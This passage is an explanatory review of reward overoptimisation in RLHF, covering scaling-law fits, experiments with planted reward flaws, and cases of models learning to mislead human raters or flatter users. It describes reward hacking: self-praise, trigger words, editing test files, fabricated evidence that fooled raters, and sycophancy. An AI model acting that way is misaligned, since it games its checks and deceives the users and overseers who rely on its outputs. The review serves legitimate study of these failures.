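Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Regressional Goodhart makes the true gain a fixed fraction of the proxy gain. Since the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, the true score under this mechanism alone would also rise in a straight line, but with a lower slope. They therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much the same in this experiment.

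They attribute the downward bend, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. On this reading, $\beta$ is smaller for larger proxies because larger proxies remain accurate further from that data. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

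This reading is plausible, but the fit can't confirm it, because anything that bends the curve downwards raises $\beta$. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value also peaks and falls, even though the proxy overrates only ordinary, middling answers. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to look at which answers the proxy overrates.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

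In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address the missing scaling law for data by asking how much true reward a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats.

In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability $p$. The gain $\Delta$ over a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards then has a limit:

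$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ comes from moving away from the starting policy. For any positive number $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of Gao's curves, where the reference score rises roughly in proportion to $d$.

The part with $M$ arises because the comparisons cover a limited number of answers. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of these. The expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer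 can come within a constant factor of the limit by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair, which ranks them all.

In practice, the KL budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If $p = 0.01$, then 300,000 comparisons give a value of 8.0 nats, and doubling the comparisons adds only 0.7. For best-of-n, the divergence is about $\log n - 1$, so the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The returns are poor, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 45%.

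Strictly, the theorem implies that the expected true reward levels off rather than falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. The warning that a larger budget risks overoptimisation therefore depends on how trained proxies behave.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with much larger models than Gao's. Their reference model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. For every proxy, they measured the highest average reference score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also tested a second method, which reweights the same answers the way ideal reinforcement learning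 with a KL penalty would.

For the smallest proxy with noise-free comparisons, they fitted four formulas to the peak scores from ten values of $M$. A perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1.

| Peak score grows with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

Across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, the predicted formula had an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.992. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but distinguishes less clearly between the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy comparisons, though no statistical test found a significant difference between the two for that proxy. The predicted formula fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free comparisons.

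These fits concern the height of the peak and do not test the advice, which is about the KL divergence at which the peak occurs and a developer should stop. Even the largest batch, 8,192 answers, reaches only about 8 nats. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or collect human preferences, and they name both as next steps. For now, the rule is a reasonable guide to how the budget should change as data accumulates, but it does not give a developer the right budget for a particular proxy.

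### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known such method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the policy that RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ aims for, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

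$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $c(x)$. What remains is a training objective that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The policy acts as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs when the reward model is removed. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. The reference standard was how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

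For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Under weak penalties, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. The largest declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

A finite set of comparisons leaves a great deal undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers, where one annotator prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. A policy satisfies DPO's objective if it gives the first two answers equal probability. It satisfies the objective equally well if it gives both zero probability and always produces the third answer, which no annotator has compared with anything. Training can therefore move probability onto unseen answers without any penalty from the data.

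Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. So the data support a rise and fall in win rate along $d$ but don't show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025), which proposes another method without a separate reward model, reports the same hump in GPT-4 win rates. It also fits Gao's curve, using a different measure of how far training has gone.

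### Replications, and one that did not collapse

Gao's models were not public, so other researchers rebuilt the experiment with open ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a reference model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The researchers reproduced Gao's results qualitatively with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They also made a version with a quarter of the comparisons wrong, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

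*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same 7-billion-parameter reference model with a smaller policy. In the first round of training, performance collapsed beyond about 200 nats, and the average reference score ended below zero. Further rounds with fresh comparisons reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) again observed the rise and fall with small proxies. They also give a theorem that, under best-of-n, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so the theorem does not imply that the true reward must eventually decline.

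The theorem is too strong as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.09 for a single draw, 0.70 for the best of 20, 0.10 for the best of 1,000 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Even then, the expected true reward can rise steadily with the number of draws, so an imperfect proxy need not produce a decline.

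Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, obtained a steady rise in practice. They asked for short programs and used the number of test cases each one got right when run as the reference standard, rather than a reward model. The proxies judged programs by surface features without running them. In a programming language with six instructions, the true score under a weak proxy peaked near $n = 512$ and then fell, as in Gao's experiment.

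They then registered their predictions before repeating the experiment in a richer language with about ten billion possible programs. They had predicted that the true score would collapse under the weak proxy, but it levelled off, going from 0.191 at $n = 256$ to 0.184 at $n = 4{,}096$, a difference within the noise. Under a stronger proxy, the true score rose from 0.056 with one draw to 0.357 with 4,096, but its share of what selecting on the tests themselves would have achieved fell from 94% when $n$ was small to 59%.

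Reddy and Karmakar did see a collapse when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on Python problems. They fitted a simple reward model to the test results of 1,600 answers and then kept it fixed. Over 400 training steps, the proxy reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The reward from running the tests reached 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, as the answers shrank to about 17 tokens. This is a single run with a deliberately weak reward model. But the reference score came from running the programs, so the fall can't be an artefact of treating a neural network's scores as the truth.

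### What the substitution buys and what it hides

The main benefit of using a reference model is scale. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their proxies on more than a million answers. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 17,500 hours. A reference model also lets the experimenter change one factor at a time and repeat a run exactly. Gao's advance prediction would hardly have been feasible with human judges, because it concerns the small difference between the peak and a point slightly past it.

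The drawback is that the reference model makes mistakes of its own. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers drawn | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
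| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge, which best-of-10 found. Selecting from more draws replaced it with nonsense, and at first the reference score fell, as it should. But the reference model gave its highest score to the pothole, the answer selected from 30,000 draws, rather than to the sponge. Gao and colleagues include the riddle to show that single questions do not follow the smooth average trend. Random errors like this may cancel out over many questions, but errors that the reference model shares with its proxies will not, and they make optimisation look safer than it is.

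A simulated annotator can also be too consistent to reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback with language models, compared several sources of preferences. Human preferences led to overoptimisation, and so did preferences from a varied group of simulated annotators with added random noise. Preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though they matched human preferences more often than the noisy group's did. An experimenter who had only the GPT-4 preferences would have concluded that developers could safely train for much longer. Overoptimisation does not require noise, since it also appeared in Gao's experiments, where the comparisons contained none. Still, if training on a simulated annotator without added noise produces no overoptimisation, that is weak evidence that training on human preferences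 would produce none.

Direct checks with people are rare but agree with the simulations. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that human evaluators preferred a policy after 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning to the starting policy. By step 158 its human rating had dropped severely, although the proxy reward had kept rising. These two measurements confirm a rise and a fall but are too few to test Gao's formula or locate the peak. The formula's coefficients are specific to particular proxies and reference models, and nobody has shown that they apply to human judgement.

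The curves also don't show what the policy exploited. The proxies in the reward-model experiments erred because they were small or were trained on few or noisy comparisons, and nobody knew beforehand what their errors would be. The same fall of half a standard deviation in the average score could come from padding, flattery or confident nonsense.

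## Experiments with a known flaw placed in the proxy

An experimenter can find out what a policy exploits by choosing the flaw in advance. They take a scorer they are willing to treat as sound, alter it in one known way, and train a policy on the altered version. They then use the original scorer as the reference standard. Because they know what the flaw rewards, they can also count the answers that exploit it at every step of training.

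### Wrong rewards in simulated worlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used an early version of this design with simulations instead of language models. They trained agents to manage road traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each simulation but trained the agents on nine deliberately wrong proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a measure that only sounds equivalent, such as one that replaced average journey time with average speed, and one measured speed only near a junction.

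Pan and colleagues then varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly at some model size, which they call a *phase transition*.

One transition occurred in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller models let their car merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road and never let it merge. For example, if all ten cars travel at 20 metres per second when the car merges, and the other nine travel at 25 when it doesn't, stopping the car raises the average speed from 20 to 22.5, even though that car never completes its journey.

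A developer would not have foreseen this from the results of smaller models. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward might have helped, because it was negative in this case. But the correlation was positive in the other cases tested, including some where the true reward fell, and in those the check would have been falsely reassuring. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but their policies wrote single answers instead of acting over many steps.

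The count of five depends on what the researchers declared the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger models reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the patient saved no money. Many doctors would say the proxy was the better objective.

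The experimenter may also miss flaws that nobody planted. Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, found a bug that held their plane at the start of the level while the game went on.

### CHERRL

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, brought the design to open-ended writing. Their environment is called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, and the proxy adds a bonus if it does:

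$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer that has the feature and a clean score of 0.5 therefore gets the same total as a perfect answer without the feature. "Unbiased" means only that the score contains no bonus; the first judge may still be biased. As a check, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

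The experiments tested each of four planted biases on both VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The *lexical* bias rewards certain words, such as "empower" in one dataset and a closing "feel free" in the other. The *format* bias rewards a fixed three-part structure, the *tone* bias rewards warm or reassuring phrases, and the *self-praise* bias rewards praise of the answer within the answer itself. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the judges were two copies of a 27-billion-parameter model.

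#### When hacking begins

To date the onset of hacking, the researchers track two quantities. The first, $G(t)$, is the average difference between the biased and clean scores at step $t$. The second, $M(t)$, is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature, where high-scoring means a proxy score of at least 0.99. After smoothing both over five steps, they define a candidate onset as

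$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \tilde{G}(t) \ge g \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{M}(t) \ge m\}$$

They calculate the onset for 12 pairs of thresholds, with $g$ at 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and $m$ at 15, 20, 25 or 30. They take the most frequent result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earned the bonus.

This definition identifies when the feature spreads, rather than when quality declines, because neither quantity requires the clean score to fall. The second quantity is also biased towards finding the feature, because an answer that earns the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while any other answer needs 0.99.

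Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the proxy score climbed while the clean score levelled off or fell. It did not appear with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are too rare in those kinds of answer for the policy to find them in time. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench's own benchmark for the medical runs.

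| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

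Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean judge raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All three VerInstruct biases left the policy worse than it started. On HealthBench, the policy still improved under the lexical and tone biases, though by less than with the clean judge, but under the self-praise bias it fell well below its starting score.

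Some of this damage would not have shown up on a more general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after clean training. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rates answers with some of the same features more highly.

#### Discoverability and exploitability

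Wang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a planted bias. *Discoverability* is how soon the policy finds it, which they measure by the onset. *Exploitability* is how fast the behaviour spreads afterwards.

They explain discoverability by how closely the feature goes together with good work early in training. Their measure is an odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, with success defined as a clean score above 0.5:

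$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers}}$$

The odds of a feature are the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't. Suppose a fifth of successful answers praise themselves (odds of 1 to 4) and a third of unsuccessful answers do (odds of 1 to 2). The odds ratio is the odds for successful answers divided by the odds for unsuccessful ones, which is 0.5 here. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers, so training that rewards success also makes the feature more common.

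In the six runs, a lower odds ratio generally went with a later onset (rank correlation −0.83). If the two were unrelated, six runs would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. This evidence is suggestive but weak, especially as the two self-praise runs account for much of the pattern and each setting was run only once.

Further runs with other bonus sizes weaken the evidence for this relationship. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held throughout, but their figures show the wrong order at both sizes. At 0.3, the VerInstruct format bias had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench lexical bias (0.88 against 0.79) but a later onset (step 316 against step 133). If the odds ratio is calculated over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the order is wrong at all three bonus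 sizes. These comparisons are between different datasets, which may affect the result, but the original comparison of six runs also included different datasets.

The evidence on exploitability is also thin, though the explanation is easier to believe. The behaviour spread quickly after onset in five of the six runs, and the exception was the run with the format bias. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical bias, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They conclude that a policy can't exploit a bias quickly if the rewarded pattern is hard for it to produce.

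Results with different bonus sizes support this. The share of answers with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, the share with the lexical feature grew from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. But only one bias in one dataset spread slowly, so the slow growth could have another cause.

### A flaw in an exact checker

CHERRL's clean judge is itself a proxy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues avoided this problem by using long sums of decimal numbers, where the true reward is exact, and planted flaws in the checker. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. With the checker that had no flaws, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

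When the checker made random mistakes, training was slower but ended at a similar level. Flaws that a policy could learn to trigger were worse. One version of the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another did the same for "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

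Rewarding the word "Certainly" leads to different behaviour from rewarding "python". A policy that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but it stops improving because nearly every answer earns the reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. A policy rewarded for "python" starts to write computer code, which it can't run, and makes up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

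$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r^*(y) - \mu}{\sigma}\right] \quad \text{over answers } y \text{ that contain } t$$

Here $r^*(y)$ is an answer's true reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true rewards of all sampled answers to the same question. A positive conditional advantage means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. When the experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, and common ones with a positive value caused a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive value spread along with correct answers and also caused a plateau, while rare ones with a negative value died out.

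This supports part of CHERRL's account of discoverability, since a rare trigger spreads more easily if it tends to accompany good work. It also suggests that the trigger's initial frequency matters a great deal, and CHERRL's odds ratio leaves that out. Adding "Certainly" to a correct sum doesn't increase its reward, but CHERRL adds its bonus to any score, so even a perfect answer scores higher if it praises itself. This difference may be why CHERRL's policies eventually learned self-praise despite its low odds ratio.

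In both CHERRL datasets, the bias that took longest to appear also did the most damage. The arithmetic experiments suggest this may be because a feature that conflicts with good work is harder for the policy to learn but displaces more good work once learned. A developer who sees no hacking in the first few hundred steps should therefore not assume that any later hacking will be mild.

A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. With a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, training reached a plateau. A checker that accepted them on only one side accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to a worse outcome, probably because training pushed the policy's estimates in one direction.

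### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A sceptic could say that these experiments find hacking because the researchers made it easy. CHERRL's bonus is worth half the scale, depends on a single feature, and in most cases rewards something the policy can produce when asked. A real scorer's errors may be smaller and more scattered, with no single trick that triggers them.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). It used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, which let some faulty programs pass. Zhang trained one group of models on these tests and another on about a hundred tests per task, with everything else the same. After 400 steps, the group trained on the weaker tests had received 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, scored with the larger set of tests, it was only 0.20 points behind,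 and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

Some wrong programs earned reward throughout training, but the policy did not learn to write more of them. Programs that passed the weak tests and failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded answers early on and 15.2% at the end. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong all differed from one another, so the policy had no common trigger to learn. The experiment was careful and its main predictions were registered in advance, but the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and longer training might give a different result.

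Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole, even an obvious one. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to artificial vulnerabilities, so in *Countdown-Code* they let the model edit the file that tests its answer, a flaw that others had documented in real training systems. Only two of eight models learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning alone, and the other six got better at the task.

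Experiments with planted flaws therefore reveal little about how often natural flaws do harm, as the objection holds. But the objection is not evidence that natural flaws work differently. Zhang's errors had no trigger, and Gupta and Joshi find that natural scorers with a trigger behave much like scorers with a planted flaw once the policy finds it. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), for instance, a policy that proposed research ideas earned almost nothing for six epochs and then nearly the maximum by the eleventh, because it had learned to submit a blank template that the judge would fill in itself.

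*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests the connection by placing a known behaviour in the policy instead of a known flaw in the judge. It uses existing judges that wrongly accept certain empty answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the policy to give 14 kinds of empty answer, each in 0.3% to 4% of its training examples. They multiplied how often the policy gave each kind by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product *exposure*. If 4% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, a step with 256 answers contains about six rewarded answers of that kind.

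In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first kind of answer to take over was always the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the kind the judge accepted most often. A flaw in the judge is therefore dangerous only if the policy is likely to produce answers that exploit it. Without the planted examples, only 19 of 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds, or about one every 36 training steps, and the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps.

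Across the runs, the time to the first exploit was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a tenth of the exposure meant about ten times the wait. If this holds at much lower exposures, which nobody has tested, a short experiment could miss a natural flaw that would be exploited in a long training run.

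## When human approval is the proxy

Human ratings are still a proxy. The developer wants good answers, but a rater spends limited time on each one and reports whether it seems good. A policy trained on ratings can therefore get higher ratings by making its answers look better, whether or not they improve. Unlike with a planted flaw, nobody has a complete list of the mistakes human raters make, so the evidence comes from tasks where an experimenter can check the raters' verdicts and from products whose developers trained on users' reactions.

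### Two early experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them a reward function. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, giving feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

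The post also describes a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to block the camera's view of it instead, which looked to the raters like a successful grasp. Even careful raters could have made this mistake, because a clip without depth cues may look the same whether or not the hand is holding anything. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

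Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how people's ratings change as optimisation pressure rises. They collected 123,169 Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, and gathered 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy against it with a KL penalty. This worked well at ordinary pressure. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries.

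The researchers then trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The same happened with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers selected summaries by best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward models.

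In this experiment the raters were the reference standard, and they noticed the decline that the reward model's scores did not reflect. A developer can catch that kind of failure by having people read some outputs. Testing whether a language model can also learn to fool the raters, as the robot hand did, requires a task whose right answer is known to the experimenter but hidden from the raters.

### Raters with three minutes

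*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two tasks of this kind. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the researchers used a hidden set of tests to determine whether the program was correct.

The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three rewards. For the passages, they used one reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which raters checked each program with an average of 2.4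 simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but didn't have time to read all of it. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
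|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In all three cases, correctness barely increased. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

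Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The raters did not try less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Nor did a few gullible people cause the result, since 71% to 90% of raters got worse, depending on the reward. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

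Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but before training it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, a model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained models' incorrect programs were also harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while those from before training typically failed the first test.

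The programming result is the least surprising of the three, because the researchers designed that reward to copy the raters' habits. The Chatbot Arena result is stronger evidence, because its users had rated general conversations for their own purposes, and a model trained on their preferences still became better at misleading different people on a different task.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing. Methods that catch deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that ordinary training produces.

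### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

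OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

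Before release, the update generally did well on tests with fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

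The trial with users was unlikely to catch this problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the new training signals. A model that had learned to please users would score well in both training and the trial. The testers' unease was the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a test written in advance.

OpenAI's account is a company's early explanation of its own mistake. The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a developer's usual checks. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI does not report a version trained without them.

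### Training for hearts, votes and verdicts

Meta ran a more controlled test on its own users, who can mark a chatbot's answer with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

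| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation warmly, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes are a clear case of causal Goodhart, because a satisfied user who is leaving may prompt both a goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye early doesn't make the user satisfied.

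The goodbyes are better evidence than the percentage changes. Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise is an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% rise is quite uncertain because the significance test assumes that prompts are independent, but one user may send many. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it is also a proxy.

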